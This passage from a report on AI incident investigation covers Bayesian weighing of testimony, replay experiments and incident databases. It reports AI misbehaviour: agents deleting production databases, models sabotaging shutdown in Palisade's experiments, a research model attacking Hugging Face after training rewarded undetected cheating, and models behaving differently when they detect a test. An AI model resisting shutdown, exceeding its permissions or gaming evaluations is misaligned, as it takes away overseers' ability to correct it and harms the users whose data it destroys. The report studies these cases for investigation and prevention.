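Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that the dental company skipped its safety tests, and a witness says it did. With *r* and *a* both at 0.5, the ratio is 3, so the probability that the company skipped the tests rises from 10% to 25%. The probability that the witness is reliable falls from 50% to 17%. In this model, trust in the witness rises if the claim was more probable than *a* before the testimony, and falls if it was less probable.

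Agreement between witnesses can be stronger evidence when they agree on something unlikely, an effect that Bovens and Hartmann's chapter *Testimony* (2003) describes as "too odd not to be true". Suppose the new version of the agent differed from the old in 100 ways, one of which caused the deletion, and all are equally likely at first. Two former employees who have never discussed the incident with each other name the same difference. If each has a 50% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable witness would pick at random from the 100, the probability that this difference was the cause rises from 1% to 99%. With only two differences to choose from, it would rise from 50% to 90%, because guesses are much more likely to match when there are fewer options. The argument fails if the witnesses have discussed the incident with each other.

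The basic model assumes that an unreliable source answers at random, so it cannot represent a liar. Merdes and colleagues compare it with a model by Olsson in which a source can be systematically wrong, so that its statements count as evidence against what it claims. Olsson's model is more realistic for contested testimony, but it can lead a listener to mistake an honest source for a liar. For example, an investigator who was sure of the company's account from the start might come to treat each true statement by the engineer as further evidence for the company.

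### Bayesian networks and tests of them

With more than a few witnesses, these calculations become hard to do by hand. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from each factor to whatever it influences, and each factor has a table of probabilities. In the dental case, arrows would run from the cause to each witness's statement, and from the engineer's grievance to the engineer's statement. If the engineer and the second employee had talked, another arrow would run from the engineer's statement to the second employee's. Software works out how each new piece of evidence changes the other probabilities. *A General Structure for Legal Arguments About Evidence Using Bayesian Networks* (Fenton, Neil and Lagnado, 2012) argues that these networks are especially well suited to legal arguments because they make the dependencies between hypotheses and evidence visible.

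The diagram represents doubts about a witness separately. In an invented murder case in *Modelling Competing Legal Arguments using Bayesian Model Comparison and Averaging* (2019), a credible eyewitness is 99 times as likely to report seeing the defendant attack the victim if the defendant is the killer. A witness who isn't credible is equally likely to report it either way. Even a 10% chance that the witness isn't credible reduces the ratio from 99 to about 16.

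Experiments have been more encouraging for networks than for analysis of competing hypotheses. Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, gave 59 people three problems with conflicting evidence, two of which also involved unreliable sources. Those who used network software scored 48% on the problems' explicit questions, compared with 20% for those who had only general training in probability. The software group also had more training, three and a half hours instead of one and a half.

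*Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) tested a version of the software for teams. The experiment assigned 256 people to work either in teams of six to nine with the software or alone with ordinary office programs. The teams did much better on every problem, though the experiment couldn't separate the effect of the software from that of teamwork. The experiment also supplied the probabilities participants needed, so it showed that people could combine probabilities better, but not that they could estimate them well for testimony from a dismissed engineer or a defensive company.

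### The search for Air France 447

One of the best-known successes of the Bayesian approach was in locating a wreck rather than determining a cause. On 1 June 2009, an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Its two flight recorders each had an underwater sound beacon. Ships listened for the beacons along the expected flight path for 31 days and heard nothing, and sonar searches in 2009 and 2010 also failed. The French air-accident authority, the BEA, then asked a team of analysts to work out where the wreck was most likely to be.

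Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) explain in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* how they estimated where the wreck lay. They knew it was within 40 nautical miles of the aircraft's last known position. They divided the probability among three scenarios: an even spread across that circle (35%), the pattern of nine earlier crashes in which aircraft had lost control (35%), and a calculation that traced the drift of recovered bodies backwards (30%). They then lowered the probability of each searched area according to how likely the search was to have found the wreck if it was there.

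The beacons' silence was the difficult part. Data from earlier crashes suggested that each beacon had an 80% chance of surviving, and the team assumed that a ship passing close enough had a 90% chance of detecting a working one. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of hearing at least one was 92%. If they were mounted so close that they would survive or fail together, the chance was 72%. The team gave the second possibility three times the weight of the first, which produced an overall chance of 77%.

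The ships therefore had a 23% chance of hearing nothing if the wreck lay in the area they had covered, and were certain to hear nothing if it lay elsewhere. If that area had started with a 50% chance of containing the wreck, the silence would have reduced it to about 19%. But broken beacons would have been silent wherever the wreck was, just as the colleague in the dental case would be silent whatever caused the deletion. Stone and colleagues doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map that assumed both had failed.

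The wreck lay in an area of high probability on the second map, well inside the zone the ships had covered. A new search, starting near the centre of the circle, found it in April 2011 after one week. A recovered beacon gave no signal when the BEA tested it with a fully charged battery. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, pointed out that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had ruled out the area because it had already been searched.

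Stone and colleagues believe that failing to plan the 2010 search this way delayed the discovery by up to a year. Welsh was less sure that a Bayesian analysis of the drift information used in 2010 would have pointed anywhere else. The team also concluded that a single calculation covering both the wreck's location and the state of the beacons would have been better than two maps, and *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) repeats this view. Likewise, when a monitor raises no alert during an AI incident, investigators should include "the monitor wasn't working" among their hypotheses and give the lack of an alert little weight until someone has checked whether it was working.

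Bayesian search is harder to apply to causes than to missing aircraft. Every possible location of the aircraft was on the map, and finding the wreck confirmed the answer. An investigator of an AI incident can't be sure that the list of possible causes is complete, and may never learn which one was correct. Even in the Air France case, the Bayesian search only located the recorders, and investigators then used the recorded data to determine why the aircraft had crashed.

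### The Rootclaim debate

A 2024 debate about the origin of COVID-19 tested the method on a question closer to those in an AI inquiry. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, had founded Rootclaim, a project to settle disputed questions by Bayesian calculation. He offered to bet $100,000 on its conclusions, one of which was that the virus had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. Peter Miller, who argued that it had come from animals, took the bet.

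Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* describes 15 hours of argument before two judges with scientific training, whom both sides had accepted. Both decided for Miller. Each made a Bayesian calculation but did not rely on it alone. One wrote that such methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity", meaning that they make reasoning easier to see but not more neutral.

The debaters, the judges, the blog's author and another viewer all put numbers on the same body of evidence, and their answers spanned 23 orders of magnitude. That range needs correcting because it includes extreme odds that Miller reached by multiplying about twenty factors. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, the blog's author accepted that Miller's calculation was "100% trolling" and a response to extreme odds that Wilf had mentioned.

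Even without Miller's estimate, the odds ranged from about 500 to 1 for a laboratory leak (Wilf) to about 1,300 to 1 against it (one of the judges). The four people who weren't debating all favoured an animal origin, but their highest and lowest odds differed by a factor of nearly 80. That is enough to turn a 90% probability into about 10%, so their agreement on the direction is much more informative than any of their figures.

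Most of the gap between Wilf and that judge came from one piece of evidence. Both started with odds of roughly 100 to 1 in favour of a leak, mainly because the outbreak had begun in a city with a major coronavirus laboratory. Because the first confirmed cases were at a market selling live animals, Wilf then halved those odds, while the judge divided them by 2,000. If people disagree like this after an AI incident, they at least know which piece of evidence to examine next.

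Wilf reasonably objected to extreme numbers. A laboratory might report that an innocent person had only a one-in-a-billion chance of matching a DNA sample, but the chance that someone mixed up the samples is far higher, which limits what the match can prove. Wilf had reduced his own figures to allow for such errors. He argued in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (Wilf, 2024) that he lost the debate because of this caution, since judges who couldn't decide between the sides ended up averaging his moderate numbers with Miller's extreme ones.

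That may explain part of the judges' arithmetic, but not their verdicts, which they said rested mainly on ordinary reasoning about the evidence. It also doesn't show that Wilf's adjustments were the right size. Astral Codex Ten suggested a better test, in which several trained people would analyse the same question separately to see whether they reached similar odds. Without such a test, Rootclaim's results are hard to distinguish from Wilf's personal judgement.

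### Are the numbers worth having?

The obvious objection to Bayesian reconstruction is that investigators invent the numbers. No survey records, for example, how often dismissed engineers wrongly blame training changes. Meester argues in *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court* that a Bayesian analysis of a whole legal case isn't feasible and that assigning actual probabilities raises serious problems. Someone who wants a particular answer can also get it by adjusting several inputs slightly, and the result will look more scientific than the opinion it is based on.

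Defenders reply that investigators already make these judgements when they call a witness "credible" or a silence "telling", and that stating them as numbers makes them easier to challenge. Investigators don't need exact values. In a sensitivity analysis, they vary each doubtful number across a plausible range to see whether the conclusion holds. In a Minnesota paternity case, for example, a genetic test matched the defendant, and only one unrelated man in 1,121 would have matched by chance. Any prior probability of paternity above about 0.8% gives a probability above 90% after the test, so people with very different priors could agree.

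The testimony in the dental case fails that test. The table uses the two original accounts and varies the engineer's ratio and the prior probability of a training fault. Past incidents might suggest a prior below 50%, for instance if permissions errors caused more of them.

| Prior probability of a training fault | Engineer's ratio | Testimony alone | With the replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 78% | 97% |
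| 50% | 1.5 | 51% | 91% |
| 20% | 5 | 47% | 90% |
| 20% | 1.5 | 21% | 73% |

The testimony alone can put the probability that the training change was the cause anywhere from 21% to 78%, so reporting only 78% would be falsely precise. With the replay, the training change is more likely than not in every row. But the replay's likelihood ratio of 10 is also an estimate. If there is a 20% chance that a flaw in the test would have produced the same result without a training fault, the ratio can't be more than 5, and the probability in the bottom row falls to 57% or less.

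A sensitivity analysis can't reveal a missing hypothesis, because it only varies the numbers already in the calculation. Before anyone sees the result, investigators can set aside some probability for "none of these", much like the "something else" column in an ACH matrix. They will have to guess how much, but leaving it out assumes that the listed hypotheses include the true cause.

The parties may disagree about which events to include or how they are connected. Neil and colleagues propose building a separate Bayesian model of each side's argument, then comparing the models and averaging their results. In a dispute like the dental case, the separate models may be more useful than the average. If the company and the engineer each had to state how likely the other's evidence would be under their own account, an investigator could see which of them had no good explanation for it.

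## Rerunning the system to test a suspected cause

Investigators can sometimes recreate an AI incident almost exactly, because an agent's behaviour depends on its model, the text the model receives and the tools it can use, and a company can keep copies of all three. Crash investigators cannot do this with a pilot, who would remember the first flight, though they can put another pilot in a simulator. In a replay, investigators run the model in the same situation many times, change one suspected cause and measure how often the harm recurs. These rates can replace some of the guesses in a Bayesian calculation.

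### Setting up a replay

To test the dismissed engineer's account in the dental case, investigators need the exact versions of the model from before and after the update. A company can change the model behind a product name, so the name alone doesn't identify the version. Investigators also need the developer's standing instructions, the supporting software, the token's permissions, the files the agent read, and the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. They should run the agent on a copy of the database.

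*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) sets a high standard for restoring the original situation. Before changing anything, its software repeated every recorded action of a failed run and checked that each result matched the original exactly. This was possible because the agent worked in a simulated online retailer whose tools always responded the same way. Outside a simulation, web pages change and other people edit files, so investigators may have to feed the agent responses stored from the original run. These work only until the agent does something it didn't do the first time.

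The next step is to reproduce the deletion with nothing changed. If the agent deletes nothing in 100 runs, the replay may lack something that mattered, or the deletion may have been a rare event. If it happens once in 1,000 runs, investigators would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They can save time by starting each run shortly before the deletion, with the earlier part of the transcript already in place, but then they can't test anything that happened earlier.

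Investigators then change one factor, here the model version, and keep everything else the same. Models pick their words partly at random, so one run of each version proves very little, and ten runs of each aren't much better. If the new version deleted the database in four of ten runs and the old one in one of ten, chance could easily explain the gap. Investigators should also decide in advance how many runs to do and what counts as a deletion. An investigator who tests 20 irrelevant factors at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance should expect one of them to look like a cause.

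### How likely it is that a factor was necessary

Suppose the investigators do 100 runs of each version, and the new one deletes the database in 40 and the old one in 8. The real deletion happened under the new version. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the chance that it would not have happened without the training change the probability of necessity, which in effect puts a number on the but-for test. When nothing else differs between the two sets of runs, it is at least

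[P(harm | factor) − P(harm | no factor)] / P(harm | factor)

which here is (0.40 − 0.08)/0.40, or 0.8.

With the training change, about 40 runs in 100 end in a deletion. Without it, about 8 still would. Even if all 8 are among the 40, the other 32 needed the change, so the change was necessary for at least 80% of the deletions. The true share could be higher, because the old version might delete the database in some runs where the new one wouldn't. If the change never prevents a deletion, the share is exactly 80%. With samples of this size, the true lower bound could be anywhere from about 60% to 90% because of sampling error alone.

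The result can't be read as a share of the blame, because the figures for different causes can add up to more than 1. If a narrower token would have prevented every loss, the probability that the broad token was necessary is 1, and the two figures add up to 1.8. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) shows a similar problem with individual steps. In an artificial run in which two steps worked together, the effects of changing one step at a time added up to more than the two steps' true total effect.

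When two causes are redundant, such as an agent and a faulty script that both send the same command, removing either one doesn't change the outcome, so it will look as if neither caused the incident. Investigators who suspect redundancy should also replay the incident with both removed.

The conclusions a rerun can support depend on what the experimenters changed. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reran its models with ChatGPT's standard set-up. A hundredfold drop in their tendency to compromise infrastructure would put the bound at 0.99. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the figure applies to the combined change and doesn't show which part mattered. It also applies to the new test, not to the July runs.

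### When the replay differs from the event

The calculation assumes that the deletion rates in the replays match those on the day of the incident. Suppose the dental agent had been working for six hours before the deletion and had lost track of its instructions, while each replay starts fresh. Under the original conditions, the new version might have deleted the database 95% of the time and the old one 90%. The bound would then be about 0.05 instead of 0.8, and more replays from a fresh start would not reveal the mistake.

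A model may also behave differently because it detects a test. If this reduces both versions' deletion rates in the same proportion, the estimate is unaffected. For example, if the new version's deletions fell from 40 to 20 and the old version's from 8 to 4, the bound would still be 0.8. But if only the new version detected the test and became more careful, its deletions might fall to 10 while the old version's stayed at 8. The bound would then drop to 0.2, making the training change look almost harmless.

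Investigators can check the models' chains of thought for signs that the models suspect a test, although a model may suspect one without writing it down. Building the replay from the real files and messages, with as few visible changes as possible, leaves fewer clues that it is a test.

### The dispute over why models resisted shutdown

Researchers used this kind of experiment to argue over a finding that Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published in July 2025. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the model received a notice that its computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs. Some of OpenAI's models did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

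The models may have resisted shutdown to survive or to finish the task, and critics suggested that Palisade had given them conflicting instructions. Palisade therefore reworded the instructions. Clearer instructions reduced the resistance, but OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task". A warning that the model would "never run again" increased resistance in every model tested, although Palisade thought the models had probably recognised that scenario as fiction.

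Models often reported that they had ignored the instruction to allow shutdown because it came from the user and the developer's instructions took priority. Palisade also tested this explanation by moving the instruction into the developer's message. If the explanation were correct, resistance should have fallen, but it rose. A replay like this can check a model's testimony even when nobody can see its reasoning.

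*Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* reports a test of the conflicting instructions by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team built a similar set-up and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition. It counted a run as compliant if the model immediately requested the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown.

| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
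| Warned in advance and told to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown overrides everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and told that it would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown only after the task was finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run under the last three conditions, with 500 runs of each. Gemini's failures to comply fell from 16% of runs to none when the instructions became clear. Even allowing for chance, this implies a probability of about 0.98 or more that the unclear instructions were necessary for the failures in this set-up.

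However, the team made two changes at that point. It told Gemini which instruction took priority, and it told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because the model had sometimes done nothing, treating that as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the 16% may therefore have been failed attempts to comply. The team also defined compliance more strictly than Palisade did, counting a model as non-compliant if it looked around before accepting the shutdown.

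The last row of the table is the best evidence against a survival drive. A model with such a drive would have had as much reason to resist after finishing the task as before.

Commenters on the post objected that unclear instructions were the wrong explanation. They suggested that the model may have reasoned that staying on would help it finish its task, and given explicit orders more weight when it had them. The two explanations are compatible. Resistance disappeared when the instructions were clear and also when there was no task left to finish, so both the ambiguity and the pursuit of the task look like but-for causes.

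In reply, Palisade's researchers agreed that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete the task, and said they had never attributed it to a general survival motive. But they had found that giving shutdown priority did not bring resistance to zero in every model. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises the rates in Palisade's later paper. A plain instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the instruction said that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and 2% when it said that shutdown should take priority over any other instruction.

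Grok 4's resistance did not fall to zero, but its result still supports the DeepMind team's main point. The drop from 67% to 2% implies that at least 97% of the remaining resistance depended on the weaker wording. The stronger wording may have worked partly through emphasis, since Palisade's 2025 version of it also used capital letters.

Palisade's researchers also argued that it is easy to find some prompt that eliminates a particular behaviour. That is a good reason not to generalise to other situations, where a model might resist for reasons that nobody thought to cover in the prompt. But it doesn't weaken the conclusion about this set-up, because the but-for test concerns only whether these models would have resisted without the ambiguity.

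A preference for survival may still play a smaller role. Palisade's "never run again" warning made models resist more. The DeepMind team's warning about being wiped had no effect, but the team tried it only with clear instructions. The two results are compatible if a preference for survival matters only when the instructions are unclear. An experiment could test this by using clear and unclear instructions, each with and without the warning, in a single set-up.

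The experiments may also show more about how models approach puzzles than about how they respond to real shutdowns. Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge in 33% of the runs where it had no advance warning and failed to comply, and in 89% of the runs where it had advance warning and failed to comply. One of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room, where a player told that taking a key will end the game might assume that the puzzle is to get the key anyway.

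### Finding the step where a run went wrong

An agent's transcript may contain hundreds of actions, and investigators have to decide which of them to change. Researchers have tried to automate this choice. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) looks for the "decisive error", a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. This is the but-for test applied to a single step. If several steps qualify, the decisive error is the earliest one.

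The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. The best automated method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the exact step was right 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in identifying the step fell to almost zero. The models tested are now old, and later methods do better.

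AgentRx, a tool from Microsoft, first writes rules that the run should have followed, such as not deleting data without the user's confirmation. It checks each step against the rules that apply and lists the violations with evidence. An AI model then uses the list to pick the step with the first error from which the agent did not recover. According to Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, in tests on 115 failed runs, AgentRx improved on simply prompting a model by 23.6 percentage points in locating that step and by 22.9% in attributing the root cause.

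A newer version of *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) covers 170 runs. It reports that accuracy in finding the exact step ranged from about 36% on open-ended web and file tasks to 82% on cloud-service incidents. The incident runs were typically only three steps long, which made the step much easier to find. Accuracy was about 2 to 13 percentage points higher with AgentRx's evidence than when the same model worked without it.

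AgentRx can also report a symptom as the cause. In one run, an agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a document and built its plan on that assumption, but AgentRx identified a safety block much later in the run as the root cause. Even a correct result doesn't explain why the model made the error, because each "root cause" is one of nine categories of error, such as misreading a tool's output.

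High scores on such benchmarks can be misleading. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that a method that always names the last step, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time. They also used replay to check 596 failures and could verify a decisive step in only 66 (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent had stopped before finishing. Replay is more promising for incidents like the dental deletion, where a harmful action took place at a definite moment, but a failure to alert anyone may have no such moment.

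Some researchers avoid doubtful labels by creating the failures themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failed runs. Its creators inserted one error into each successful run and kept the runs that then failed. But the insertions can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that, for the two agent systems that record reasoning, a classifier found the error in 95–100% of runs by reading one step at a time, without tracing how one step led to another. In other tests with inserted faults, the system in *VERSE* (2026) identified the right kind of fault 62.0% of the time but the exact step only 36.9% of the time.

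Canale and Soulis use replay to score an AI model's diagnosis of a failed run. The model reads the run and proposes one replacement action. The researchers restore the situation just before that step, substitute the action and let the original agent continue five times. As a placebo, they also let it continue five times from its original action, so that they don't credit the diagnosis for a lucky recovery. On 62 failures, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, although the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. The researchers had chosen failures that recurred consistently, so the method may work less well on a one-off accident.

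A repair can succeed without identifying the original cause, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. In the dental case, replacing the deletion with a question to the user would save the database whether the training change or the missing label was at fault. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore distinguishes the decisive step, whose correction would have prevented the failure, from the origin, the earliest deviation that led to the failure. Investigators can use the decisive step to design a safeguard, but they need to find the origin to explain the behaviour.

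### Testing causes in training

If the new version of the dental agent deletes far more than the old one, the update probably caused the difference, but an update can contain many kinds of training. In July 2026, METR published a proposal for investigating what drove an AI system's misbehaviour and how training produced it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. The researchers would also use AI classifiers to search the training data and, in the deepest investigations, measure the effect of removing parts of it.

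Searching the training data can show how often similar behaviour occurred and whether training rewarded it. OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face attack found that training had rewarded such behaviour. But in reinforcement learning, the model produces the behaviour that training then rewards or penalises. A rewarded instance of cheating may therefore mean that training taught the model to cheat, or that the model already tended to cheat and the data only reflect that tendency. Investigators should check whether the behaviour became more common after the rewards.

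Comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers usually save during training, helps investigators find when a behaviour emerged. If four successive checkpoints of the dental agent deleted the database in 2%, 2%, 3% and 30% of replays, investigators would concentrate on the training between the third and the fourth. METR's list of questions includes whether the behaviour emerged suddenly, and a jump like this is much easier to trace than a slow rise. Even then, everything that changed during that period remains a possible cause. In OpenAI's case, rewards for undetected cheating, training in teamwork and access to a message board overlapped.

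Retraining a model without the suspected data can separate that data's effect from other possible causes. If investigators suspect that an update taught a model to pause less often for approval, they could take the checkpoint from just before the update and train it twice more, once with the examples that rewarded fewer pauses and once with neutral examples in their place. They need to repeat the original training because training involves chance, and the repeat may not produce the same behaviour. Replaying the incident 1,000 times with one retrained model measures that model's behaviour precisely, but it counts as only one trial of the training. A convincing comparison therefore needs several models retrained with each set of examples.

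Retraining without the suspected cause may be affordable for a small update, but much less so for a frontier model. A smaller model would be cheaper to retrain, though it might never show the behaviour. The test can also mislead when causes are redundant. If rewards for cheating and training in teamwork could each have produced the behaviour, removing only one would leave the behaviour in place, and the one removed would seem to have played no part.

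METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. It also asks whether the developer's planned fix would reliably address the cause. Investigators can test this by running the repaired model in the original situation and in variations the developer did not use in training. A model that has only learned to avoid the original mistake may still fail in the variations.

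The most important replay of the Hugging Face attack is currently impossible. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the research model behind most of the attack, so they could not query it. That is a reasonable precaution with a model that has broken into another company, but it rules out METR's first test. The encryption suggests that the model still exists, so a controlled replay may be possible later. Rerunning GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, would be easier, but it was trained differently and might not respond the same way.

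The incident itself partly substitutes for a rerun. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had started a different message board about five hours before the main one, and that the main board's founder did not know about it. Agents in the same test therefore came up with the idea at least twice, which makes it less likely to have been a fluke. But both groups had the same kind of tasks and shared the same package store, so the repetition doesn't show which of those conditions mattered.

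With access to the research model and a safe copy of the test, investigators could rerun it and tell the agents that the scorer checks only the flag. If the original agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer, agents in the rerun should submit the flags they have calculated and stop. They would carry on if the original agents had wanted access for its own sake. Agents on a shared board influence one another, so each rerun of the whole board would count as one trial. Investigators would need several boards with the new instruction and several without it. Doing this at full scale would take a lot of compute, because the original test involved tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days.

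## Incident databases as evidence about causes

A replay shows how one model behaves in one situation. Databases of past incidents cover far more models and situations in much less detail, and investigators can consult them without a company's permission. But most of the records come from news coverage, so they often include contested testimony from those incidents.

### How a report becomes a record

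Anyone can submit a source, such as a news article or a court filing, to the AI Incident Database. An editor stores it as a report and either attaches it to an existing incident or writes a new incident record. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to base a new record on a public document that directly establishes the event, such as a regulator's notice, or, if there is none, on an independent report with clear sourcing. The record's description is about 500 characters long and leaves out technical claims that the sources don't establish, which in a contested case may well include the cause.

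Editors deal with disputed facts mainly through wording. They write "allegedly" or "reportedly" about claims in a pending lawsuit, and keep that wording if the parties settle without an admission. If a court or regulator formally finds a violation, editors state the finding directly. An editor's note can explain a dispute over whether AI was involved.

The AI Incident Database keeps rival accounts of an incident in the attached reports. The paper that introduced it, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), gave disagreement over how to describe incidents fairly as one reason for keeping several reports on each. Incidents had no titles then, partly because companies and non-profit groups would have struggled to agree on them. An investigator should read every attached report, since the summary may omit the relevant disagreement.

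The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is more automated. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) explains that a news platform supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards and unrelated material. Articles that appear more than four days apart may end up as separate incidents. This is a particular problem in contested cases, where a correction or rival account often comes weeks after the first story. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists court rulings and regulators' decisions as planned additions, which would add formally tested accounts.

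The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository also accepts public submissions, which editors review. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), it draws mainly on news and trade media. Its definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, requires the event to become public, so it excludes incidents that companies keep secret.

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) counted 1,597 records in the AI Incident Database on 27 July 2026. AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues wrote their paper in the spring. *From Incidents to Insights* reported in 2025 that the AIAAIC repository had hundreds of entries.

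AIM's total is much larger partly because it includes duplicates. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the trend, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The number of matches rose almost tenfold, but four individual cases are too few to show a trend.

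### Labels for causes

Of the sets of labels in the AI Incident Database, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) is the one most concerned with causes. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes GMF, which is designed to record what a system was for, how its makers built it and which technical failure led to the harm. Labellers mark each label "known", meaning nearly certain, or "potential", meaning more likely than usual. They also link it to passages in the reports and explain their choice.

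News reports rarely contain enough technical detail to identify a cause, so the labeller looks up earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal and combines their labels with expert knowledge to infer the likely technology and failure. This is a sensible way to form a hypothesis, but it makes the totals for each cause hard to interpret. Suppose a labeller guesses that skewed training data caused one mistranslation. Later mistranslations may get the same label partly because the first one did, so the cause will look more common even though nobody has learned anything new about the systems.

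Pittaras and McGregor assigned an average of 3.78 failure causes to each of the first 41 incidents, and 51% of all labels were only "potential". The labels counted include the systems' goals, which are nearly always known. If every goal was known, about 61% of the remaining labels were "potential". Anyone who uses these labels to estimate how common a cause is should count the "known" ones separately.

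Coverage is also patchy. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reported that 188 of more than 750 incidents had GMF labels. Sidhu and colleagues found in 2026 that nobody had applied any of the hosted sets to the whole database.

MIT researchers devised a simpler scheme for classifying risks and now also use it for incidents. It records whether a human or an AI system caused the harm (entity), whether the harm was intentional (intent), and whether it happened before or after deployment (timing). The scheme can separate misuse from malfunction across thousands of records, but it would help little in explaining why the dental database was deleted. Someone using the scheme could reasonably enter "AI, unintentional, after deployment" whether the agent acted because of its training or because of a missing label.

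### Whether labellers agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between labellers with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 80% of incidents and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Engineers can agree closely on technical faults in running services, because they usually have detailed records of them. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 for four kinds of root cause, such as infrastructure failures, based on a second labelling of 31 of its 156 incidents. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports 0.93 for root causes, although its researchers labelled in several rounds and used the best result.

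Labels based on news reports have weaker support. Pittaras and McGregor gave no agreement figure for their first GMF labels, though they suggested requiring a minimum level of agreement in later versions. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) measured agreement on labels based on news reports, but these labels covered which work tasks an incident involved, which is easier to judge than its cause. Two researchers reached a kappa of 0.89. A language model scored 0.76 against the researchers' agreed labels, then 0.97 after they refined its instructions. The researchers tested the new instructions on the same 100 incidents, so the second figure probably overstates the model's performance.

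Labellers can all agree on a cause and still be wrong. If every article about a deletion repeats the supplier's explanation that a permissions error caused it, careful labellers will agree on that cause whether or not the explanation is true.

### Causes inferred by language models

In June 2024, Simon Mylius made an early attempt to extract more than labels from incident reports. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Mylius applied fault-tree analysis to AI incidents, using language models to infer candidate causes from the reports. A language model working from a news story can mostly offer branches that sound plausible, without the logs and interviews that an investigator could cite as evidence for each one. The resulting tree quickly gives investigators explanations to check, including some they might have missed, but the number of branches doesn't show how well supported they are.

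Much of the later work uses models for the narrower task of sorting incidents. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tested a well-known list of security weaknesses against 6,639 incidents. Three language models independently assigned each incident to one of 20 categories or marked it as fitting none. The researchers treated disagreement between the models as a sign of an ambiguous case, which shows where people should read the original reports. They trusted the results less for 342 incidents from the AIAAIC repository, whose entries read like journalism.

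Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to pick out the incidents relevant to a precisely worded question. On two such questions, the model's decisions differed from people's decisions no more than people's decisions differed from each other. The researchers call this a sanity check because they had too few comparisons for a statistical test. The check also covered only whether an incident matched a description, which is much easier to establish than why the incident happened.

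### What past cases can add to a dispute

Past cases are most useful for suggesting explanations. Someone investigating the dental deletion could look up the similar losses at PocketOS and Replit. The PocketOS case would suggest searching for a stray token, and the Replit case would suggest checking whether the agent had ignored an instruction to change nothing. Both cases also show that deleted data may be recoverable even after someone has said it is not.

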